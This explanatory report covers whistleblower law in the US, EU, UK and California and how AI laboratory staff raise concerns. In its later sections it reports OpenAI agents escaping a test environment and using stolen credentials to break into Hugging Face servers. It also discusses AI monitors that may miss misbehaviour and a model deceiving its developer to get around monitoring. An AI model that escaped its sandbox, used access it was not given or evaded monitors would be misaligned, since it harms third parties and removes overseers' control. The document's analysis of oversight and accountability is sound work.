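The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids federal agencies from retaliating against employees for certain disclosures. The Federal Circuit (2025) explained in an earlier case that a disclosure is protected only if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, serious waste of public money, abuse of authority, or a specific and substantial threat to people's health or safety. Staff of private companies, including AI developers, depend on other laws.

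Officials who objected to Robodebt could point to a law that required fortnightly assessment. No comparable rule barred the VA from using a slow classifier, so the fellow's case rested on a claim of gross mismanagement.

A case for retaliation goes through several stages:

1. The employee complains to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates. If it closes the investigation or does not respond, the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*.
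2. The Board accepts the appeal only if the employee makes non-frivolous allegations that he or she made a protected disclosure and that the agency took action because of it.
3. The employee must then prove that the disclosure was protected by "preponderant evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Final Order* (2024) applies this standard in another employee's case.
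4. The agency can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The Navy succeeded with this defence in a case that a federal appeals court decided in October 2025, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report November 18 2025* (2025).

The Board dismissed the fellow's appeal at the second stage. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his post, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal. The court held that he had alleged enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether his figures were right or whether the VA had punished him for them.

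### When a bad decision becomes gross mismanagement

The law does not treat every employee's belief that a manager made a mistake as whistleblowing. An error counts as gross mismanagement only if it is so serious that the conclusion that the agency erred is "not debatable among reasonable people". Choosing a promising tool that later disappoints would rarely qualify, because sensible managers could have disagreed about it beforehand.

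According to Santiago, the Federal Circuit found it plausible that the VA's conduct met this test. The department handled more than 1.5 million claims a year and had deployed an unmodified tool on live claims. By then, according to the fellow, it had received his evidence that the tool was slowing claims processing.

At a hearing, the VA may argue that a reasonable manager could have expected the new version to help even though the classifier was the same. Oguntade wrote that the new version would add further labels when a claim entered the system, such as whether the veteran was homeless, and that this "may speed up the processing times". By his formula, having all such labels in place from the start could save weeks. But a claim labelled with the wrong main condition would still need correcting, however many other labels it had, and the VA could have tried the new version on a small sample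 first.

The legal test for a protected disclosure is whether a disinterested observer, given the main facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out, would reasonably see them as evidence of wrongdoing. The fellow does not have to prove that the tool slowed claims, but personal conviction alone is not enough. An imperfect analysis can still support a protected disclosure, but an employee who skips an easy check risks losing legal protection as well as reaching the wrong conclusion. If a glance at the data would have shown that the tool's claims contained twice as many conditions as the manual ones, a disinterested observer might not have blamed the tool for the delay.

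The court called the disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported" and rejected the view that they were "vague, conclusory or facially insufficient". The fellow had named the tool, given the size of the delay and the number of claims behind it, and identified the component that the VA left unchanged. Anyone with access to the same records could repeat the calculation. The Board could not have assessed a general statement that "the AI is hurting veterans", however sincere.

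Other facts will matter more when the Board considers why he lost his post. His warnings to his supervisor and the chief technology officer show who knew of his concerns and when. The recommendation to end his contract came within about two months after he approached the chief technology officer, and his rating makes poor performance a less convincing explanation. The VA could still show that it had an independent reason, such as a cut to the fellowship's funding.

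### Room for experiments

A concurring opinion warned that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog. The concern is reasonable because if every unsuccessful trial could later count as gross mismanagement, officials might stop trying new tools or try them without measuring the results.

According to the same opinion, the department "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. An agency can experiment freely and still respond to evidence of harm. Before a trial starts, it can choose which outcome to measure, set the length of delay that would end the trial, and name the person who will respond to staff who report problems. An employee who found a five-day delay would then be reporting a result that the trial was set up to collect.

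### The tools that followed

The VA continued to automate its claims work, setting up an Office of Automated Benefits Delivery in October 2021. Two months later, the office started a project on claims for higher payments for high blood pressure. According to the department's inspector general (VA OIG), the VA chose that condition because its rating criteria are objective. Objective criteria also make errors easier to find, because a reviewer can compare the rating with the recorded blood pressure.

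VA staff now use a tool called Automated Decision Support, which collects evidence for the person deciding a claim. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse, a news site covering the military, that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. In November 2026, Hogan reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that VA employees said an automated tool for speeding up claims review made mistakes that could lead to benefits being delayed or denied.

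Government Executive (2026) reports that VA official Sandra Flint told a congressional hearing in April that if information appeared to be missing from the tool, the person deciding the claim could go and find it. It also reports that Representative Maxine Dexter said people helping veterans with claims in her district thought decisions were getting faster but errors were increasing. Flint's statement doesn't establish how often staff have time to look for missing information.

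To settle this disagreement, the VA would need to have staff decide a random sample of claims without the tool. Experienced raters would then check those decisions and a matching set made with the tool, without being told which were which. Comparing waiting times would not be enough, since both sides could accept that the tool is quick.

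## What whistleblowing law protects

The Veterans Affairs fellow could accuse his managers of gross mismanagement because US law protects federal employees who report it. To be protected, employees of private companies usually have to show that they reported illegal conduct or a danger to the public. Whether the law protects someone who reports rubber-stamping therefore depends on where they work and which rules their employer must follow.

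Suppose a travel insurer with 40 employees uses software that recommends refusing certain claims. A claims handler there notices that colleagues approve these refusals without opening the files. The insurer tells customers by letter that a member of staff has considered their claim. The handler reports this to a manager, and a month later the insurer dismisses the handler.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

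The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including data protection, consumer protection, product safety and financial services.

The handler's report would probably qualify. If nobody considers the claims, the refusals are solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only under certain conditions. The false statement in the letters may also break consumer law. Even if Article 22 did not apply because an employee approved every refusal, as the insurer might argue, the report could still qualify because the Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. Having an employee approve refusals without considering the claims, in order to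 avoid Article 22, arguably defeats the purpose of that article.

The handler needs only to have had reasonable grounds, at the time of the report, to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. They do not have to prove a breach. Once the handler shows that they made the report and were dismissed, a court must presume that the dismissal was retaliation. The insurer then has to prove that it had a justified reason for the dismissal.

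Whistleblowing law protects not only employees but also self-employed people, trainees, volunteers, board members, contractors' staff, job applicants and former workers, if they learned of a breach through their work or while applying for it. A self-employed driver who reported that a platform was closing accounts without review could qualify, as could a colleague who helped the driver make the report.

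Private employers with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. An online shop with 40 employees is normally exempt, but the travel insurer is not, because the threshold does not apply to insurers and many other financial firms. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the person who reported what it has done or plans to do, and why. Member states decide whether employers have to accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

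The handler may also report to the member state's designated authority without telling the insurer first. The authority has the same seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

The Directive protects people who go public only if at least one of these conditions is met:

- They reported to an authority, whether or not they had first reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed.
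- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for instance because it could do irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably not lead to effective action, for instance because the authority is involved in the breach.

If the insurer acknowledges the handler's report on 8 March, it has until 8 June to respond. If the handler then reports to the authority, they may have to wait until September, or December in a justified case, to meet the first condition. Reporting to the authority in March instead would have saved three months. Employees who went directly to reporters, as some at Cigna and naviHealth did, would need to meet one of the other two conditions, unless their country protects journalists' sources under a separate law.

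National laws do not always meet the Directive's standards. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to implement it, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers. But in 2024 the European Commission found that several states needed to improve the range of breaches their laws covered and their protection against retaliation.

### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, has applied the Directive to infringements of the Act itself. Before then, a person who reported a problem with AI had to connect it to an area the Directive already covered, such as data protection.

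The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not postpone Article 87. Employees therefore have protection for reporting infringements of the Act, but an employer cannot infringe a duty that has not started. Suppose a recruiter finds that the managers who oversee a hiring tool have had no training. The employer's duty to assign trained people begins on 2 December 2027, so a report made before then would not reveal a breach of that duty. If the managers also reject candidates without reading their answers, the recruiter can already report a possible breach of the GDPR.

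Reports may become protected shortly before the duty starts, because the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A recruiter who learned in November 2027 that the employer had no plans for training would have a much stronger case for protection.

Other parts of the Act already apply. One bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work from their voices or faces, which could matter to call-centre staff. Another sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether Article 87 would protect someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of its own AI.

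The Act adds little for the claims handler. Its high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so software that refuses travel claims may never face the high-risk duties. The deadlines for other uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, moved to December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, has its own reporting tool. The Commission launched it on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can submit documents anonymously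 in any EU language, then answer questions and follow progress through a secure inbox.

According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and states within fourteen whether it has the power to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For the tool's first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act, so they depended mainly on confidentiality.

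The handler would usually have to go to a different authority. Under Regulation 2026/1744, national authorities still supervise most companies that only use AI, and data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The AI Office also runs the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the tool requires no professional connection, so customers can use it. But it is not anonymous, and it accepts only complaints about AI systems that the Office alone supervises.

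### Protected disclosures in the UK

UK law on protected disclosures is in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. To be protected, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. An employer may not penalise a worker for a protected disclosure, and a dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it.

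The handler would have a good argument for protection. The letters hide customers' right under UK data protection law to obtain human intervention, because they wrongly claim that a person has already considered the case. The handler could reasonably believe that the insurer was breaching its legal obligations, and the number of customers affected would help show a public interest.

Telling the employer is the simplest route to protection. If the handler reports to a designated regulator instead, they must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit. The conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter still. UK law does not generally require employers to set up a reporting channel or reply by a deadline, so the handler could be protected from dismissal and still never receive an answer.

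### California's SB 53

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 have applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. They mainly protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that these incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

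A covered employee may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of California's rules for frontier developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the report may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. A developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports.

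Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Software that wrongly refused $200 to each of 10 million customers would cause a $2 billion loss, but through millions of separate decisions.

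Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a covered employee only has to believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger or violation to use the channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the developer must send the person who reported monthly updates and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries. An employee would therefore hear from the company at least twice before an EU employer's three-month deadline.

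Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53's definition of a covered employee as narrow, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it ambiguous. According to the Institute, employees outside the definition are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An engineer in a developer's billing team who reported alarming test results might therefore be unprotected.

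SB 53 does not protect the claims handler, whose employer does not develop frontier models.

### Other American laws

In California, the handler would rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. According to *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a commentary on the state's plans for AI policy, the section protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company.

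The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so the handler would have to identify another rule the insurer had broken. At a Californian health insurer this would be fairly easy, because state law requires a clinician to consider each refusal on medical grounds. At a travel insurer, the handler might point to a law against misleading customers.

New York and Illinois also protect employees who report certain dangers even when no law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold quote the Illinois standard, which requires a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Both states also regulate large developers of frontier AI, through New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These acts don't cover other companies, so their employees depend on the general whistleblowing laws, which staff at AI developers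 can also use.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covered reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security, as well as violations of federal law. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, July 2026) still asked legislators to protect reports of dangers that involve no violation of law.

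An employee of a listed company may also be able to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for possible fraud if it falsely told investors that a person reviews every claim. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that when such a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the employee may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. However, the chance of an award may be small. By March 2026 the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, and its total awards had fallen steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

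### Harmful decisions that break no law

Suppose the travel insurer corrects its letters, telling customers that software made the decision and how to ask for a human review. It also meets the other legal conditions for automated decisions. But the software refuses every claim that lacks an original receipt, so customers whose receipts were in their stolen luggage get nothing, and few of them ask for a review. Assume that the policy's terms and insurance law allow this.

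The handler may know better than anyone how many honest customers the rule hurts. The table compares how the laws would probably treat a report of each practice.

| Law | Unread refusals with false letters | Lawful refusals for missing receipts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected | Not protected, unless national law goes further |
| UK protected disclosures | Protected | Not protected |
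| California's general law | Protected if the practice breaks a law | Not protected |
| New York's and Illinois's general laws | Protected if the practice breaks a law | Protected only if there is a danger to health or safety |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |

Even the broader standard in New York and Illinois would not help, because losing the value of a suitcase does not endanger anyone's health or safety. A health insurer's employee might have a stronger case if software caused lawful but dangerous delays to cancer treatment. The employee could argue that the delays threatened public health, though the insurer might reply that they endangered individual patients rather than the public.

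Ganz and Koch want laws on AI whistleblowing to cover dangers to public health and safety whatever their cause, as New York's general law does, rather than only the routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53. Bullock and Arnold similarly favour a test based on how serious and likely the danger is. They oppose protecting such reports only when the company has broken its own policy, because companies could then reduce their exposure by adopting weaker policies. Under that rule, employees would have more protected grounds for reporting at a company that promised human review of every claim than at one that promised nothing.

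These proposals would help staff who see a model's dangerous capabilities, but would not cover lawful automation that causes only financial loss. Extending the federal concept of gross mismanagement to private companies could cover some of these cases, but courts would then have to judge many ordinary business decisions. A narrower protection would cover employees who report evidence that an automated process often produces wrong results. To qualify, the handler would have to show that the receipt rule was rejecting many genuine claims, and a general objection to strict rules would not be enough.

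Ganz and Koch also propose stronger remedies. Once an employee showed that the report contributed to the retaliation, a private employer would have to meet the same "clear and convincing" standard as a federal agency. Any dismissal or other penalty within 90 days of a report would be presumed retaliatory, as under California's SB 497. That presumption would have helped the Veterans Affairs fellow, who lost his post less than 90 days after approaching the chief technology officer.

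Some of the remedies Ganz and Koch propose are specific to AI companies. They cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median annual pay at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They want compensation to cover lost equity explicitly, because otherwise an engineer could win a case and recover only about half of the lost pay. They also want temporary permission to stay for foreign employees who would lose their visas along with their jobs, and protection for safety researchers who report risks as part of their normal work, since an employer might argue that these researchers were only doing their jobs.

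Ganz and Koch support the case for such laws with research that credits whistleblowers in other industries with exposing 40 per cent of fraud, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. These figures are encouraging, but they concern fraud, which is already illegal. Employees may find it harder to recognise harmful automation that breaks no law, and an authority that receives a report about it may have no power to act.

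### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Employers worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets, such as a fraud model's thresholds. The EU Directive allows whistleblowers to disclose such secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. An authority that receives a report may use the secrets only as far as it needs to follow up. Whistleblowers are not liable for how they obtained the information unless they did so through an act that is a crime in its own right, such as hacking.

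This gives the handler a reason to be selective. A few of the letters and a log showing that colleagues approved 200 refusals in five minutes would support the allegation without revealing how the fraud model works. If the allegation were that the model itself discriminated, the authority might need to see its inputs and weights.

Bullock and Arnold argue that a secure government hotline for AI disclosures would assure companies that officials were handling their secrets properly, and give whistleblowers more confidence that somebody would use the information. Ganz and Koch also recommend confidential reporting to authorities, but they advise against asking US legislators to protect public disclosures, because such protection would be unprecedented there.

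The handler might conclude from the approval log that colleagues had not read the 200 files, when they had read them all the day before in another system. The Directive would still protect the handler if that belief was reasonable, but anyone who knowingly makes a false report faces penalties. People named in a report keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and authorities must protect their identities during the investigation.

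Debevoise, which advises employers, recommends taking even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since an otherwise baseless complaint may contain one legitimate concern. It also recommends using investigators with AI expertise and responding promptly, partly because frustrated employees are more likely to go outside the company. US Justice Department policy gives companies another reason to act quickly, because a company that reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, even if the employee has already gone to the department.

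The firm adds that whistleblowers may lack context, and suggests explaining the costs and business effects of the alternatives when appropriate. Such an explanation could resolve a disagreement about the receipt rule, which the insurer might have adopted after a wave of false claims. To answer an allegation that nobody reads the files, the insurer would instead have to produce the records from the other system.

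## How staff of AI laboratories raise concerns

Employees of AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, are often the first people able to notice that a model is dangerous or that nobody is properly supervising it. Much of what worries them breaks no law, so whistleblowing statutes may not protect them if they report it. They therefore depend heavily on the reporting channels their employers provide.

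AI also does a growing share of the work these employees supervise. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If that supervision were weak, outsiders would probably learn of it only from someone inside the company.

### What the 26 per cent measures

The estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for letting the public track how AI companies build new models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company graded its work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI plays no part at AL0, the lowest level. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises, and at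 AL5 it works with no human involvement. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where people and AI collaborate, but none was at AL5.

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a training run has slowed. Claude leads the work if it chooses the tests, runs them and proposes a fix for the engineer to approve. The two collaborate if the engineer picks each test after discussing the previous result with Claude.

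Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The result depends a good deal on where that model drew the line between AL3 and AL4. At least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3, so moving a tenth of that work up to AL4 would raise Claude's share from 26 to about 32 per cent.

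Verifying a Claude model's contribution requires evidence beyond another Claude model's grade. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the proposal, Park (2026) notes that outside confirmation would need a common method, and that a third party or another company's model would have to check the grading model.

The estimate also does not measure how closely people supervise. One engineer may study Claude's evidence before approving the repair, while another clicks "Approve" by reflex, as Boonstra's colleagues at Google Cloud began to do. Claude would have led the work in both cases, and both engineers are on the loop, but only the first has much control over the result.

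Anthropic reported separately on the software that monitors its AI agents. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion actions, or about 0.002 per cent. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. IT之家 reports that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. At one flagged transcript in 2,000, software nearly always decides whether suspicious behaviour deserves human attention.

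Fifty transcripts a week could be enough if the software ranks them well. Park suggests that Anthropic publish how often its monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour and let outsiders try to evade the monitors. Without such tests, a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, just as a low override rate by human reviewers is ambiguous.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, evaluates AI models and investigates the risk that people lose control of them. AI companies give it access to their models but do not pay it for this work. METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier,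 and that METR believed AI was responsible for much of the speed-up. These findings fit Anthropic's account of AI doing far more of the research, but they do not test the 26 per cent figure.

### Policies that outsiders could not compare

An engineer with job offers from several AI laboratories might ask each one who receives reports of concerns, whether staff can report anonymously and whether a report can reach the board. They might also ask how the laboratory prevents retaliation, whether employees may report to someone outside it, and how many reports it has received and acted on.

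In mid-2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, found that five of the six major AI companies it looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies. The Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) names OpenAI as the exception and cites a Future of Life Institute index that listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral as having no public policy.

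All six companies claimed to have internal channels and to protect the people who used them. None published figures on the channels' use or results. Only OpenAI had a published policy to consult on who received reports, anonymity, access to the board and outside recipients. The Initiative compared how open the companies were and did not rate their policies, so a company with an unpublished policy could still have treated its employees well.

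A reporting channel can fail in several ways. Reports may go straight to the managers involved, or to a personnel department that does not understand them. Retaliation can be subtle, as when a company moves the person who complained rather than the person responsible. Centrelink did something similar when it stopped Ms Smith from serving customers with debt problems. One AI employee told the Initiative that using the official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked.

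A company's whistleblowing policy can also protect employees whose reports the law does not cover. Many laboratories have published rules for testing and restricting dangerous models, but breaking those rules is not always illegal. The Initiative points out that an employee who reported a breach that was not illegal would be protected only if the policy covered it and gave employees rights they could enforce in court.

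### From the right to warn to a campaign for publication

In *Right to Warn*, a 2024 open letter, current and former AI employees asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [companies] accountable to the public". The board could still act if the chief executive was the problem, and a regulator might be able to compel an answer if the board was unwilling to act. An independent organisation could supply technical knowledge that a regulator lacked.

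The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the wider criticism of OpenAI at the time. According to the Initiative, the company published its policy after public pressure over contracts that restricted former employees from criticising it. California's SB 53 has since met part of the letter's demand by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel and report regularly to their directors. But the only outside disclosures it protects are those to public authorities, so the demand for an independent organisation to receive concerns is still unmet.

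The Initiative began its own campaign in mid-2025 with the support of more than 20 organisations, including Transparency International. First, it asked companies to publish their full policies, including who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and how long they take. Second, it asked for results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how much employees trust the system.

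The number of reports that a laboratory receives and acts on would be more informative than its reporting policy. Suppose one laboratory receives 40 reports in a year and acts on 12, while another receives none. The second laboratory may have no problems, or its employees may be unaware of the reporting channel or afraid to use it. If a staff survey found that only a fifth of them could name the person who receives reports, fear or lack of awareness would be the more likely explanation.

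Companies have little reason to keep the policies secret, since describing who investigates a complaint reveals nothing about how to build a model. The campaign also cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of the people who received awards had first tried to raise the matter internally. The figures show that employees often start inside the company, but not how often that works, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no need to go to the Commission.

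The campaign's immediate result was a public record of which companies had shown their policies. Publishing a policy does not prevent disputes about how a laboratory treats employees who talk to outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI, the only one of the six with a published policy, became the subject of the most prominent such dispute.

### More than 1,100 signatures

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, to get information for a task. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures, according to Park.

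The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, a more limited request than the call to slow down that news reports often describe.

The letter was an escalation by a large group, which gave the signatories some protection because a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of its researchers. An employee who privately worries about the pace of development also learns from such a letter that many colleagues do too. But a letter that so many people can sign has to be general. This one proposed a policy and did not report a particular breach, so it would probably not count as a protected disclosure under most of the laws that cover AI employees, and an investigator would have nothing specific to look into.

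Company leaders moved towards the signatories' position in September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed. The letter may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's public resignation a few days earlier. The signatories had addressed their letter to the government, which did less. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement in late September that set out voluntary steps and largely left the companies to police themselves.

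### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. News organisations called him the Anthropic whistleblower that autumn. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic over unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had contributed to his decision.

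On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed him among the whistleblowers at the hearing, along with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena.

Coxon told the council that AI companies have a startup's habit of moving fast and fixing things later. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that he said AI now writes most of their code and staff no longer check it very carefully. He also thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI systems if companies continued on their current path, and that this could end in human extinction.

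These statements need different kinds of evidence. The prediction about losing control is a judgement, and other experts who know the same facts disagree about it. His remark about code describes what he could have seen at work. Anthropic's figures support the first half of the remark. According to Park, the company had already reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its merged code. The second half is a general impression without numbers, but the companies could test it. They have records of how long reviewers spent on each change, and a manager could plant harmless errors in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers caught.

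Kokotajlo said laboratories are poor, and getting worse, at detecting misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He added that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. If so, no human controlled the agents for a time, whatever the company's procedures required.

Turner described opposing a deal between Google and the Pentagon from inside the company. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Most employees do not manage to put a detailed alternative before someone so senior, but nothing obliged Google to wait for the review or explain why it had not. Colleen Taylor's warning about Robodebt also reached the head of the department but did not change the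 outcome.

Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their companies were focused on safety. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that a 1, 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable, and that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. Menin called this "flippant at best". The council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fines AI companies pay for breaking the law.

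Resigning let Coxon speak to a much larger audience than an internal report would have reached. It also ended his access to the company's records, so he could no longer collect evidence about code review or see whether it improved. Employees who stay keep that access, but they have more to lose by speaking.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a week before the dispute became public on 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety leadership.

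OpenAI had allowed METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was their technical contact. In late August the two organisations published a detailed report that showed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. They described their investigation as "brief". On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access.

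The table lists the reasons the researchers say they were given, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
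| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI said publicly that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

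Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers and gave their handling of information as the reason. OpenAI had brought in METR, so it did not forbid all contact with METR. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

Wang's account supports OpenAI on one point, since an executive's email has no obvious connection with METR, but it does not settle whether her dismissal was fair. Having access to an inbox is different from having permission to read it. The fairness of the dismissal depends mostly on whether she opened messages after she stopped needing them for work, which the mail system's logs should show. If she asked the IT department to remove her access, as she says she did, that would also count in her favour.

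The essential evidence about Korbak and Balesni is what they told METR or other organisations and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. Korbak said the company told him its reason orally, did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep the details from the press, because describing a leak can make it worse, but that would not explain withholding them from Korbak, who already knew what he had said. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. He expected it not to, because he believed the stated reasons were a pretext.

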